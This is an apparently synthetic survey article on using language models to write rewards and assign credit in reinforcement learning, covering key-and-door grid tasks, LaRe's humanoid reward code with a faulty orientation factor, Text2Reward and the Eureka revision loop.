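# Language models as a source of rewards and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

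## Sparse rewards, credit assignment and what a prior can supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes in response, and it receives a number called the reward. It learns to maximize its total reward. Learning is slow when rewards come rarely or late, because most attempts then provide almost no information about how to do better. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, often contain information that would help, such as the fact that keys open locked doors. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for ways to turn this information into rewards, or into judgements about which of an agent's steps mattered.

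### The key-and-door task

The basic terms are easiest to see in a small example that researchers use widely, under names such as DoorKey and KeyRoom. A wall divides a grid of squares into two rooms. The agent starts in one room, which also contains a key. It must pick up the key, unlock the door in the wall and walk to a goal square in the other room. Reaching the goal pays 1 and every other step pays 0. (In MiniGrid, the software behind many of the experiments, slowness costs something: according to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), success after t steps pays 1 − 0.9t/t_max, where t_max is the limit on steps.)

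The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. An *action* is a move the agent can make. MiniGrid has seven, including turning, stepping forward, picking something up and toggling a door. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning changes the policy. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or the step limit. A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step, as it is here. An *episodic reward* is a single number given only at the end of the episode. In the key room, the sparse reward is also episodic.

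What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on its 20th action has a return of 0.99¹⁹ from the start, about 0.83. If it takes 40 actions, the return is about 0.68, so discounting favours the shorter route.

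The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Picking up the key earns no reward, but it moves the agent to a state of higher value. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures this kind of gain, where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the agent is facing the key, and its current, poor policy picks it up one time in ten. The agent goes on to reach the goal in 11% of episodes if it picks up the key and in 1% if it does something else. Ignoring the discount, the value of the state is 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02. Picking up the key therefore has an advantage of +0.09, and doing anything else has an advantage of −0.01.

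An agent with a table of these advantages would already know how to improve. Without one, it has to estimate them from its own episodes, and almost all of its early episodes end with a reward of 0.

### Why random exploration rarely finds the reward

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this makes reward very hard to find. The agent descends an N × N grid one row at a time, choosing left or right at each step, and reaches a chest in the far corner only if all N choices are correct. A random agent succeeds with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average, which is about a thousand for N = 10 and more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) for N = 50. On the same grid, an agent that has the chest as its target, and heads towards it whenever it has learned which action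 leads that way, needs at most N episodes.

A wrong step does less harm in the key room, because the agent can walk back. The task is hard because of bottlenecks, a few states that a random agent has to reach in order. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and the opening action only in the single state where it stands in front of the door with the key in hand.

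A random agent's chance of success falls quickly as a task requires more earlier steps. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) reports how often a random agent unlocks each achievement in Crafter, a survival game in which the player needs wood to make a table and a table to make a pickaxe. The agent collects wood in 24.4% of episodes, places a table in 4.4%, makes a wooden pickaxe in 0.3% and makes a stone pickaxe in less than 0.1%.

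In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard learning algorithm on the key room for 3,000 episodes using only the sparse reward. In its last hundred episodes, it reached the goal 99.8% of the time on a 5 × 5 grid but 2.3% of the time on an 8 × 8 grid. A general curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for meeting unfamiliar observations, did not help on the larger grid, where the best of three settings reached 0.9%. A reward handwritten by a person who knew the task reached 100%. Knowing what the task requires is therefore enough to solve the 8 × 8 room, and the open question is whether a language model can write the reward instead.

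### Which steps earned the reward

An agent that has reached the goal once still has to learn which of its actions helped. Suppose it gets there by chance after 300 steps, having turned in circles, picked up the key, dropped it, picked it up again and walked into walls. All 300 steps came before the reward, but perhaps only 20 were necessary. *Credit assignment* is the task of distinguishing those steps from the rest. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and defines it as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. In one of the survey's examples, the first action alone determines whether the agent will be rewarded. The later actions in a successful episode deserve no credit, even though they belong to a good policy, because any other actions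 would have led to the same reward.

The simplest learning rules make every action in a successful episode more likely. Over many successes the effect on useless actions cancels out, but an agent with sparse rewards has few successes. The same difficulty arises when the agent is a language model in training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a programming benchmark on which an attempt ran to about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) and was graded only at the end. Common training methods give every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if one wrong command early on makes the attempt fail, the dozens of sound commands after it are penalized equally.

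Some of the missing information is not in the log. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted roughly here to the key room. A hidden switch is up in half of the episodes. The agent goes left whenever it is up and right whenever it is down, and always succeeds. It may be that left always works and right fails when the switch is up, or that right always works and left fails when the switch is down. The log of moves and outcomes is identical in both cases, but left is the better action in the first and the worse in the second, so no method that uses only the log can recover even the sign of the credit. An experimenter who can restore the exact situation can find out by trying the other action. Otherwise, the answer has to come from outside the log, and it can come from prior knowledge.

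*Reward design* is the choice of what to reward, such as reaching the goal, while credit assignment means working out which earlier actions made success possible, such as picking up the key at step 112. In practice the two overlap, because the usual way to fix a credit problem is to change the reward. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives a typical handmade example for the key room, with rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door, and 0.01 for each step towards the current target. The agent now learns at once that the key matters, but its objective has also changed somewhat. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in their *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* that such additions can bias an agent towards inferior policies.

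*Temporal* credit assignment divides credit among the steps of one agent. If two agents share the room, and one fetches the key while the other walks to the goal, a single reward of 1 also has to be divided between them, which is called *multi-agent* credit assignment.

### What "prior" means here

A *language model prior* is the information a pretrained language model already contains about a task before the agent has gathered any data in it. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that ordinary learning algorithms discard the names and descriptions of their variables. For example, a language model can use the heading "age" on a column of numbers, which an ordinary algorithm would ignore.

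Reinforcement learning can use a language model's prior knowledge at several points. Most directly, the model evaluates a description of what the agent did, and that evaluation is used as the reward.

A prior can also score states, so that standing at the door with the key rates higher than standing in a corner without it, and the agent earns extra reward for moving to a higher-rated state. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) examines the limits of such scores for Jev, a pretrained model that answers with choices, ratings or probabilities and generates no text. A rating on a fixed scale can serve as a reward or rank states. It cannot replace a value function, because learning a value requires adding a reward to a discounted value, and a rating scale fixes the order of its levels but not the distances between them.

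A more modest option is for the model only to identify which variables matter, such as holding the key, the state of the door and the distance to the goal, and which do not, such as the colour of the walls. In Qu, Jiang and colleagues' *Latent Reward* (2024), the model picks out such variables, and how much each contributes to the reward is learned from the agent's own episodes. Finally, the model can judge steps the agent has already taken. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024), Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues show a model the key room before and after a single action and ask whether that action achieved a subgoal.

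Very little of this is a prior in the statistician's sense. A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, which is updated by Bayes' rule after each new observation. Osband and colleagues' agent has one. It starts with equal odds that the chest holds treasure or a bomb, and one look inside tells it which. Choi and colleagues come close to this when they ask which of two variables causes the other. They add the logarithm of the model's odds to the log odds from the data. If the model favours one direction by 4 to 1 and the data favour the opposite one by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 2.5 to 1 for the direction the data favour.

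Their method for reinforcement learning has no such correction. It adds a bonus to the task's reward, equal to the probability that the model calls an action "good" minus the probability that it calls it "bad". An action with 80% for good and 10% for bad gets a bonus of 0.7, even after a million episodes in which it never led to any task reward. The agent's policy can still learn from those episodes, but the bonus stays the same. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) is an exception that takes a properly Bayesian approach, treating a fixed language model's probabilities over actions as the prior and deriving a posterior from the rewards. In most of the work on rewards, whether a mistaken prior gets corrected depends on how the method is built.

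### The first experiments

Choi and colleagues used a language model's judgments to supplement an existing reward, while Kwon, Xie and colleagues used such judgments as the whole reward in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023). Their prompt to GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) contained a description of the task, the user's objective (as a few examples or a phrase), a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program converted the answer to 1 or 0, which the agent received as its reward.

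The experiments covered three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the agent accepts or rejects. The agent had to imitate users with different thresholds, such as refusing anything below 30%. In four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, it had to find outcomes that, for example, gave both players equal rewards or maximized total welfare. In DealOrNoDeal, a negotiation of up to 100 steps, it had to bargain in a given style, such as stubborn or versatile. The baseline was a conventional model trained on the same few examples or, for the two-player games, GPT-3 without any stated objective. The figures give the trained agents' accuracy by the true objective.

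| Task | Baseline | GPT-3's answers as reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The average gain is about 35 percentage points. In the two-player games, only 61% of GPT-3's labels were correct, but the agents trained on those labels did better than that because an agent needs to find only one of the acceptable outcomes. In a pilot, ten people rated agents trained for their chosen style at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for agents trained for the opposite style.

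These experiments were about reward design. The first two tasks last a single step, so they involve no temporal credit assignment. In the negotiation, GPT-3 judged the exchange as a whole, and the learning algorithm had to work out which remarks had mattered. The model would have to do more in the key room.

### Three premises

One assumption is that the model has the relevant knowledge. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled which payoffs went with which actions in the two-player games, GPT-3's accuracy fell for most objectives. They suspect that it had seen the games in their usual form during training. Puzzles with keys and doors are familiar in the same way, so success on them is weak evidence that the model would succeed on tasks nobody has written about.

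Using a language model's knowledge also requires expressing it in the task's own variables. A MiniGrid agent receives a 7 × 7 × 3 array of codes for the type, colour and state of each visible object, and the word "key" appears nowhere in it. Kwon and colleagues got round this by writing two programs for each task, one to turn the game into text and one to turn the model's answer into a number. Qu and colleagues treat the mismatch between language and the task's variables as a central obstacle.

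The last premise is that an agent trained on the resulting reward learns the intended behaviour, and learns it faster. Wang and colleagues' measurements show that this can fail. With a reward function that a language model wrote in one attempt, average success on the 8 × 8 key room rose from 2.3% to 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so most runs either nearly solved the task or almost completely failed it. The same procedure lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2% on LavaGap, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and from 99.8% to 85.3% on the 5 × 5 key room, which the agent solves without help.

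## The gap between knowledge in words and states in numbers

A language model supplies knowledge of a task in words, such as "the robot should be on its feet". The program that runs the task holds a *symbolic state*, an array of numbers or codes without explanations. To turn the statement into a reward, an experimenter needs a function that takes the state and the action and returns a high number when the statement is true and a low one when it is false. The *linguistic-symbolic gap* is whatever that function requires beyond the statement. Qu and colleagues say the problem arises in low-level control, where the agent has no ready-made skills, such as "fetch the key", for the words to refer to.

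Five different things can be missing.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | a layout the model can read | a map drawn in characters, which the model receives as one long string of tokens |
| Reference | which entry stands for which thing | entry 0 of a robot's state is the height of its torso |
| Convention | units, signs and the order of axes | one program stores a rotation as w, x, y, z and another as x, y, z, w |
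| Weighting | how much each factor counts | a metre of height against a unit of turning force |
| Dynamics | what an action does | which joints a robot must move to get up |

Good documentation can settle reference and convention, because someone chose the order of the entries and could write it down. Weighting and dynamics usually require data from the task. An error in any one of these four can spoil a reward.

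### Maps drawn in characters

A character map has rows and columns, but a language model reads it as a single sequence of tokens. A tokenizer can merge a run of wall characters into one token, and then vertically adjacent cells are no longer a fixed number of tokens apart.

Pignatelli and colleagues measured the effect of layout with a version of the key room from MiniHack, a research environment based on the dungeon game NetHack. They collected 256 single moves, 171 of which picked up the key or unlocked the door, and asked language models which moves had done so. One prompt showed the whole screen, 21 rows of 79 characters, and another only a 9 × 9 square around the agent. They put a space between neighbouring cells to make each cell a separate token, except in one further test. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of reported achievements that were real with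 the share of real achievements that the model reported.

| Model | Whole screen | Whole screen, no spaces | 9 × 9 crop | 9 × 9 crop, no spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Command R | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
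| Gemma 2B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Cropping helped five of the seven models and slightly hurt the two Llamas. Pignatelli and colleagues think it helps because the relevant cells are no longer lost among many tokens. Gemma 2B gained the most, finding 131 of the 171 achievements with the crop, but it also falsely reported an achievement in 42 of the 85 moves that had none. Spacing had no consistent effect. Llama 3 70B found only 15 achievements on the whole screen without spaces, down from 85 with them, but it did better without spaces on the crop.

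Other small changes to the prompt mattered as much. When the models had to propose the subgoals themselves, cropping the screen lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 0.80 to 0.45. Stating which action the agent had taken raised Mixtral's score from 0.74 to 0.83 on the whole screen and lowered Llama 3 70B's from 0.66 to 0.46. The game was the same throughout, so a low score in one layout is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. These are fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

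The same prompts include a list of symbols in which a vertical bar can mean a wall or an open door, and a plus sign means a closed door. When the agent opens a door, the map therefore changes as if the door had turned into a wall.

### A robot's posture in 376 numbers

A program can pick out any entry in a numerical state by its position, so layout matters less. The other kinds of gap remain, and several appear in a scoring function that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote for Qu and colleagues' method LaRe.

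In the HumanoidStandup task, a simulated robot with two arms and two legs starts on the ground and has to stand up and stay up by applying torques (turning forces) at its joints. Its state has 376 entries, the first 45 of which are positions and velocities. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the task and a list of what the entries mean, and asked for a function that returns several factors (six in their appendix's example), each measuring one aspect of the robot's current situation.

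| Factor | Formula |
|---|---|
| Height | entry 0, the height of the torso |
| Orientation | 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of entries 1–4 |
| Torso motion | 1 / (1 + speed + rate of turning) |
| Joint angles | 1 / (1 + sum of the absolute joint angles) |
| Joint motion | 1 / (1 + overall joint speed) |
| Torque | 1 / (1 + overall torque) |

Each formula uses the right entries, judging by *Humanoid Standup*, the page that documents this version of the task in the Gymnasium software library.

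The orientation factor does go wrong. Entries 1–4 hold a *quaternion*, a set of four numbers that describes a rotation. For a turn by an angle θ about some axis, w is cos(θ/2), and x, y and z are the direction of the axis multiplied by sin(θ/2). The squares of the four numbers add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to between 1 and 2, and the factor lies between −1 and 0. It reaches its maximum of 0 when only one of the four numbers is nonzero, which happens with no rotation or with a half-turn about a coordinate axis.

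A comment in GPT-4o's code gives the unrotated position as the ideal, apparently on the assumption that an unrotated torso is upright. In this simulator, an unrotated torso is lying down. According to the documentation, the robot starts on the ground with a quaternion of (1, 0, 0, 0), plus a little random noise. Getting up takes a quarter-turn from there. The scores below were calculated from the formula in the printed code, without running the robot.

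| Position of the torso | Quaternion (w, x, y, z) | Orientation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, as at the start | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Lying, turned over by a half-turn | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Standing | (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) | −0.41 |
| Standing, facing 90° to the side | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

A robot flat on its back or front scores between 0 and −0.41, depending on the direction it lies in, and a standing robot scores between −0.41 and −1. The factor meant to reward an upright posture therefore never favours standing over lying flat. It also changes with the compass direction the robot faces, which has nothing to do with the task. A correct factor would apply the rotation to the torso's long axis and measure how far the result points upwards. GPT-4o would have needed to know where the axis points before any rotation to write such a factor, and the printed prompt does not include this.

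The formula would have been faulty even if an unrotated torso were upright, because a torso turned upside down by a half-turn would still get the full score of 0. The wording may have contributed to the error, since both the prompt and the documentation describe these four entries as angles. If they had been angles measured from upright, small values would have been better.

The prompt also lists the four numbers in the wrong order, as x, y, z, w. Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup* page for that version of the task had the same mistake, and the page for the next version corrects the order to w, x, y, z. NVIDIA's *Coordinate Frame and Rotation Conventions*, a documentation page for robot-control software, also gives w, x, y, z for MuJoCo, the simulator the task runs on, but x, y, z, w for the common tools SciPy and ROS. The mistake does no harm here because the function sums absolute values, and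 their order doesn't affect the sum. A more careful function that compared the entries with GPT-4o's stated ideal of (0, 0, 0, 1) would have treated a half-turn as no rotation. NVIDIA warns that such mix-ups cause "silent bugs", in which the robot moves but in the wrong direction or with the wrong orientation.

Even a correct list of entries can go out of date. The newer version of HumanoidStandup leaves out some entries that were always zero, which shortens the state from 376 numbers to 348. As a result, entry 180 describes the distribution of mass in the older version and the motion of a body part in the newer one, but code that reads this entry runs in both.

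The function also doesn't specify how much each factor should count. A robot that lies still in its starting position, with its limbs straight and no torque, gets the highest possible score on every factor except height. If a program simply added up the six factors, and standing raised the torso by 1.2 metres, standing still would score 0.2 to 0.8 points more than lying still after the orientation factor's deduction. The robot would lose points while getting up. If its torso moved at half a metre per second while turning at one radian per second, the motion factor alone would drop from 1 to 0.4.

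The task's real reward has very different proportions. It divides the height by a short time interval, so a metre of height is worth 20 points at every step, according to the current documentation's figures. The torque penalty can never exceed 0.27 points. The same description, "stand up without using too much force", fits both versions because it doesn't specify the ratio between the height reward and the torque penalty.

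LaRe has some protection against these faults because it learns each factor's contribution from the agent's episodes. It can learn to ignore the orientation factor or to count it negatively.

### What an action does

A model may know that the robot should stand, and read every entry of its state correctly, without knowing which torques would lift it. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested a language model's knowledge of what actions do by having it predict what the agent would observe next in three text-based environments. These were NetHack, Wordle (a game of guessing a hidden word from coloured hints) and five of the harder tasks from MiniWob, a set of small web-page tasks such as ticking the right checkboxes. The model was right 65% of the time in MiniWob, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack.

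The models' lack of knowledge only partly explains the low figures. In Wordle the next hint depends on a word the player cannot see, and NetHack hides much of the dungeon, so even an expert could not predict every observation. The MiniWob tasks are fully observable and deterministic, so this limit does not apply to them.

In a second, easier probe, the models had to choose which of two observations, one real and one picked at random, followed from a given action. In a reversed form, they saw the situation before and after an action and had to choose which of two actions had been taken. Guessing would score 50%. Klissarov and colleagues describe the results as relatively poor in both forms and conclude that the models had a limited grasp of what actions do.

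They suggest this may be why GPT-4o performed poorly at choosing actions everywhere except in MiniWob. Yet agents trained on rewards derived from smaller models' preferences succeeded in the same environments. Gaps in a model's knowledge of the dynamics seem to matter less when it provides rewards than when it plans. To judge progress, the model has to recognise a better situation, and the agent can learn by trial and error how to reach it. This stops working when judging a situation requires predicting what happens next, for example whether a strong-looking position in a chess-like game is about to collapse.

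### Text and code as bridges

One remedy is to describe the environment in words, as Kwon and colleagues did. Qu and colleagues object that this takes considerable manual effort. It also means that a person interprets the numbers for the model. To write "the robot is lying on its back", that person must already have worked out what the quaternion means, which is the step GPT-4o got wrong. If the translation only lists 45 positions and velocities in words, the model still has to interpret them.

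In LaRe, the language model writes its knowledge as a program, which then runs directly on the numbers without further calls to the model. This removes the problem of format and reduces the problem of reference to listing the state's entries in the prompt. Qu and colleagues took that list from the tasks' documentation, so any mistakes in the documentation carry over, as happened with the quaternion labels.

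Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, LaRe adds a procedure called *self-verification*:

1. GPT-4o writes five candidate functions, each with its reasoning about which behaviours are good or bad and where the state shows them.
2. It receives all five and writes a merged function that includes all their factors, plus any important ones they missed.
3. A test program runs the merged function on states and actions collected beforehand at random. If the function fails, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again until the code runs.

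Qu and colleagues counted how many functions ran with and without the third step. They also compared how closely, on average, the factors and the raw entries of the state followed the task's true reward at each time step. The tasks included controlling two robots, the humanoid and a running "half-cheetah", and playing two games for six agents, one about covering landmarks without colliding and one about catching prey.

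| Task | Ran without the test | Ran with the test | Correlation of raw entries with true reward | Correlation of factors with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 0% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Catching prey | 20% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| HumanoidStandup | 40% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The test was necessary with GPT-4o, since most functions failed without it. The 100% figure is guaranteed because the procedure repeats until the code runs. The test doesn't check whether the code has the right meaning, so the orientation factor would pass. Checking the meaning would require comparing the scores of states whose quality is already known, such as one with the robot standing and one with it lying down. Random states are a poor source of these for HumanoidStandup, because random torques are unlikely to bring the robot to its feet.

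The merging step does not guard against a wrong factor either, because the language model is instructed to combine everything and add what is missing, but not to remove mistakes. Qu and colleagues found that merging still improved the agents' results, which they attribute to less randomness in the choice of factors.

The correlations are better evidence that the functions captured something real. About five or six factors replaced up to 376 entries and followed the true reward more closely in all four tasks, though only weakly in the prey game. An average correlation can still hide one factor that correlates negatively with the true reward.

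### How much the prompt has to supply

Klissarov and colleagues tested how much reward code depends on outside help, using MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. In one condition, the code had to work from camera images, and the extra help was an expert's demonstration. In the other, it worked from *proprioceptive* observations (numerical readings of the robot's own state), and the extra help was background knowledge about how the environment functions. They measured the success rates of agents trained on the resulting rewards.

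| Observations | Model writing the code | Without the help | With the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | GPT-4o | 0% | 79% |
| Proprioceptive | GPT-4o | 5% | 76% |
| Proprioceptive | Llama 3 70B | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4o presumably had the relevant general knowledge, such as what an open drawer looks like, in every condition. It lacked a connection between that knowledge and the data, and supplying one raised its success rate from near zero to about three in four. Llama 3 70B received the same background information but benefited little, so information in the prompt is not sufficient by itself. The experiment does not separate the kinds of gap, because a demonstration can reveal what the parts of an image refer to but also shows how the arm moves and what success looks like.

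Both kinds of help also require somebody to record the expert or describe the environment's functions. Klissarov and colleagues point out that this may be practical in a controlled simulation but much harder elsewhere. In the same comparison, a reward model trained on preferences between images reached 72% without either kind of help. It used PaliGemma, a smaller model that reads images and text.

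### Formal descriptions of the task

A different approach is to have the language model write a description in a restricted formal language, which leaves less room for error than free-form code. A *reward machine* is one such description. It divides a task into stages, and a named event moves the agent from one stage to the next and pays a reward. For the key room, it could look like this:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
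|---|---|---|---|
| No key | agent holds the key | Has key | 0.1 |
| Has key | door is open | Door open | 0.1 |
| Door open | agent is at the goal | Finished | 1 |

The machine keeps track of the current stage, so it can reward the agent only once for picking up the key, even if the agent drops it and picks it up again. A single score for the current situation cannot do this unless the state records what happened before. People can also read the table and notice a missing step.

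A *behaviour tree*, a format common in robotics and video games, describes a task as a tree of conditions and actions. Each part of the tree returns success, failure or "still running". A "sequence" runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" tries its branches until one succeeds. In the key room, a sequence could have the agent get the key, open the door and go to the goal. The first step could be a fallback that checks whether the agent already holds the key and, if not, has it fetch the key. An experimenter can turn the tree into a reward function by rewarding the agent the first time each step succeeds.

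Both formats suit language models, which usually express such knowledge as an ordered list of steps. But someone still has to write the test that decides whether "agent holds the key" is true of a given array of codes. For the humanoid, testing whether "torso is upright" would require the same quaternion calculation that GPT-4o got wrong. The advantage is that the translation from words to numbers is limited to a few short tests, each with a yes-or-no answer that a person can check against example states. Tasks without clear stages, such as running as fast as possible, gain little from either format.

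### Fine-tuning on the task's own observations

If a model cannot interpret the observations at all, further training may help. Klissarov and colleagues tried this on a MetaWorld task where a robot arm must sweep an object into a hole. Rewards based on PaliGemma's preferences led to only 15% success. The model also had a *perplexity* (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 16.03 on written descriptions of the task's images. The researchers took both numbers as signs of poor understanding.

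They then had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task and trained PaliGemma to produce the same captions. A few passes through about 100 image–caption pairs were enough to produce a large improvement in the agent's success. PaliGemma's performance fell only slightly on general tests of reasoning about images, and it improved on one of them, a test about diagrams.

For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate an expert's actions on the task directly. Whenever this improved the model's performance substantially, the model also lost some of its earlier general knowledge. They think direct imitation may be the more effective of the two methods if the only goal is success on this task.

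Training on captions teaches a model what the observations show, which addresses format and reference. It does not by itself teach the model how much each factor should count or what an action will do. It also requires correct captions. Here they came from GPT-4o, a stronger model that could already describe the scene. For a state such as the humanoid's 376 numbers, the captions would have to come from a person or program that can already tell whether the humanoid is standing or lying down.

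## Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the whole reward function, including the weights, rather than only the factors, as GPT-4o did in LaRe. Like LaRe's factors, this code runs without further calls to the model, which matters when a simulator runs thousands of copies of a robot at once. A person can also read and correct the code. First attempts are often poor, though, and much of the research since 2023 is about improving them.

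### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model little freedom. They wrote a set of simple reward terms, and GPT-4 chose which ones to use and with which numbers. The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

where rᵢ measures how far term i is from its target ψᵢ, n turns this into a size that is never negative, and wᵢ is the term's weight. Suppose GPT-4 sets a target height of 0.6 metres with a weight of 5, and n is the absolute value. A robot whose body is at 0.4 metres then loses 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, and at 0.6 metres it loses nothing.

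GPT-4 first filled in a form describing the motion, with blanks for details such as which two objects should be close together, and then translated the form into function calls that set the targets and weights. Skipping the form made the rewards worse. When the task was to open a drawer, GPT-4 often included a reward for the drawer being open but left out one for the hand approaching it. Such a reward describes the goal correctly but, like a sparse reward, gives no guidance until the hand happens to move the drawer.

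A planner, rather than a learned policy, used these rewards to choose the robots' actions. It simulated possible sequences of actions, started on the best one and planned again at the next step. The tests covered nine tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm and hand. The system handled 90% of them reliably, compared with 50% for a method in which GPT-4 called ready-made skills. It also pushed and grasped objects with a real arm once the reward included a term for steady movement. Before that, the planner had found movements that the hardware could not perform.

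The template limits what a reward can express. Each type of robot needs its own template, and the reward cannot change over time, for example from reaching for an object to lifting it.

### Writing the whole function

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the template. GPT-4 received the goal in one sentence and Python classes that describe the environment by naming each object and its properties. It also received a list of useful functions, such as one for quaternion calculations, and in some experiments one example of a reward written for another task. It then wrote the reward as an ordinary program. As in LaRe, the model corrected code that crashed, which reduced the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

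On 13 of 17 tasks for simulated robot arms, agents trained on this code did about as well as or better than agents trained on experts' reward functions, in both success rate and speed of learning. The example helped mostly by showing GPT-4 how to divide a task into stages. The code then used conditional statements to separate approaching, grasping and lifting, whereas without the example GPT-4 tended to add up the rewards for all the stages at once, which worked less well. The example could also mislead GPT-4, as in a door-opening task where the code written with an example omitted the reward for moving the door.

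Some of the gains over expert-written rewards need a closer look. In another door-opening task, the generated code beat the expert's reward partly because it left out the final stage of holding the door still. This made the task easier to learn, and the agent finished it in a slightly different way.

Xie and colleagues also trained simulated robots to perform six movements that had no expert-written reward, including a backflip for a one-legged hopper. After watching videos of the attempts, they judged 94% to 100% successful. They also took two policies trained in simulation, one for picking up cubes and one for stacking them, and ran them on a real Franka Panda arm after minor calibration.

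When a reward failed, a person watched a video of the result and described the problem. GPT-4's reward for making a four-legged robot lie down did not specify which way up it should lie, and one sentence of feedback fixed this. On cube stacking, two rounds of feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the starting code was fairly good, but helped less when the code was worse.

### The Eureka loop

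Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revisions. Their method has become the standard comparison for later work. It runs as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines the variables for the robot and the objects. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task and general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns the total reward and also the value of every term in it.
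3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each function that runs.
4. A task score, F, measures how well each policy performs, and the program picks the function with the highest-scoring policy.
5. The program summarises that policy's training in text, listing the values of F and of every reward term at regular intervals. Ma and colleagues call this *reward reflection*.
6. GPT-4 receives the best function and the summary, and writes 16 new functions. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for five rounds in total.

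The summary comes with instructions that tell GPT-4 how to interpret it. If a term barely changes during training, the agent cannot optimise it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the entire function. Each round builds on the best function from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. At the end, the program returns the best function from any round.

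Ma and colleagues illustrate three kinds of revision with an example in which a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation.

| Part of the reward | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the target orientation | sharpness parameter of 20 | sharpness parameter of 30 |
| Distance from fingertips to object | the distance itself | exp(−10 × distance) |
| Speed of rotation | no term | a penalty for speeds above 0.5 |

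The earlier distance term has the wrong sign, so it gives a higher reward when the fingertips are further away. The revision corrects this, but its new penalty, exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), shrinks as speed increases. It is about 1 just above the threshold but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so a fast spin is barely penalized. The loop keeps a reward function if the resulting policy scores well, without checking whether each term does what its name suggests.

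### Results against human-written rewards

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator. They ranged from balancing a pole on a cart, where the observation has 4 numbers, to turning an object with a robot hand, where it has 211. The other 20 required two robot hands to work together, for example to open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other.

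Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, according to the paper's summary. That figure appears to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on 24 of 29 tasks (all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones).

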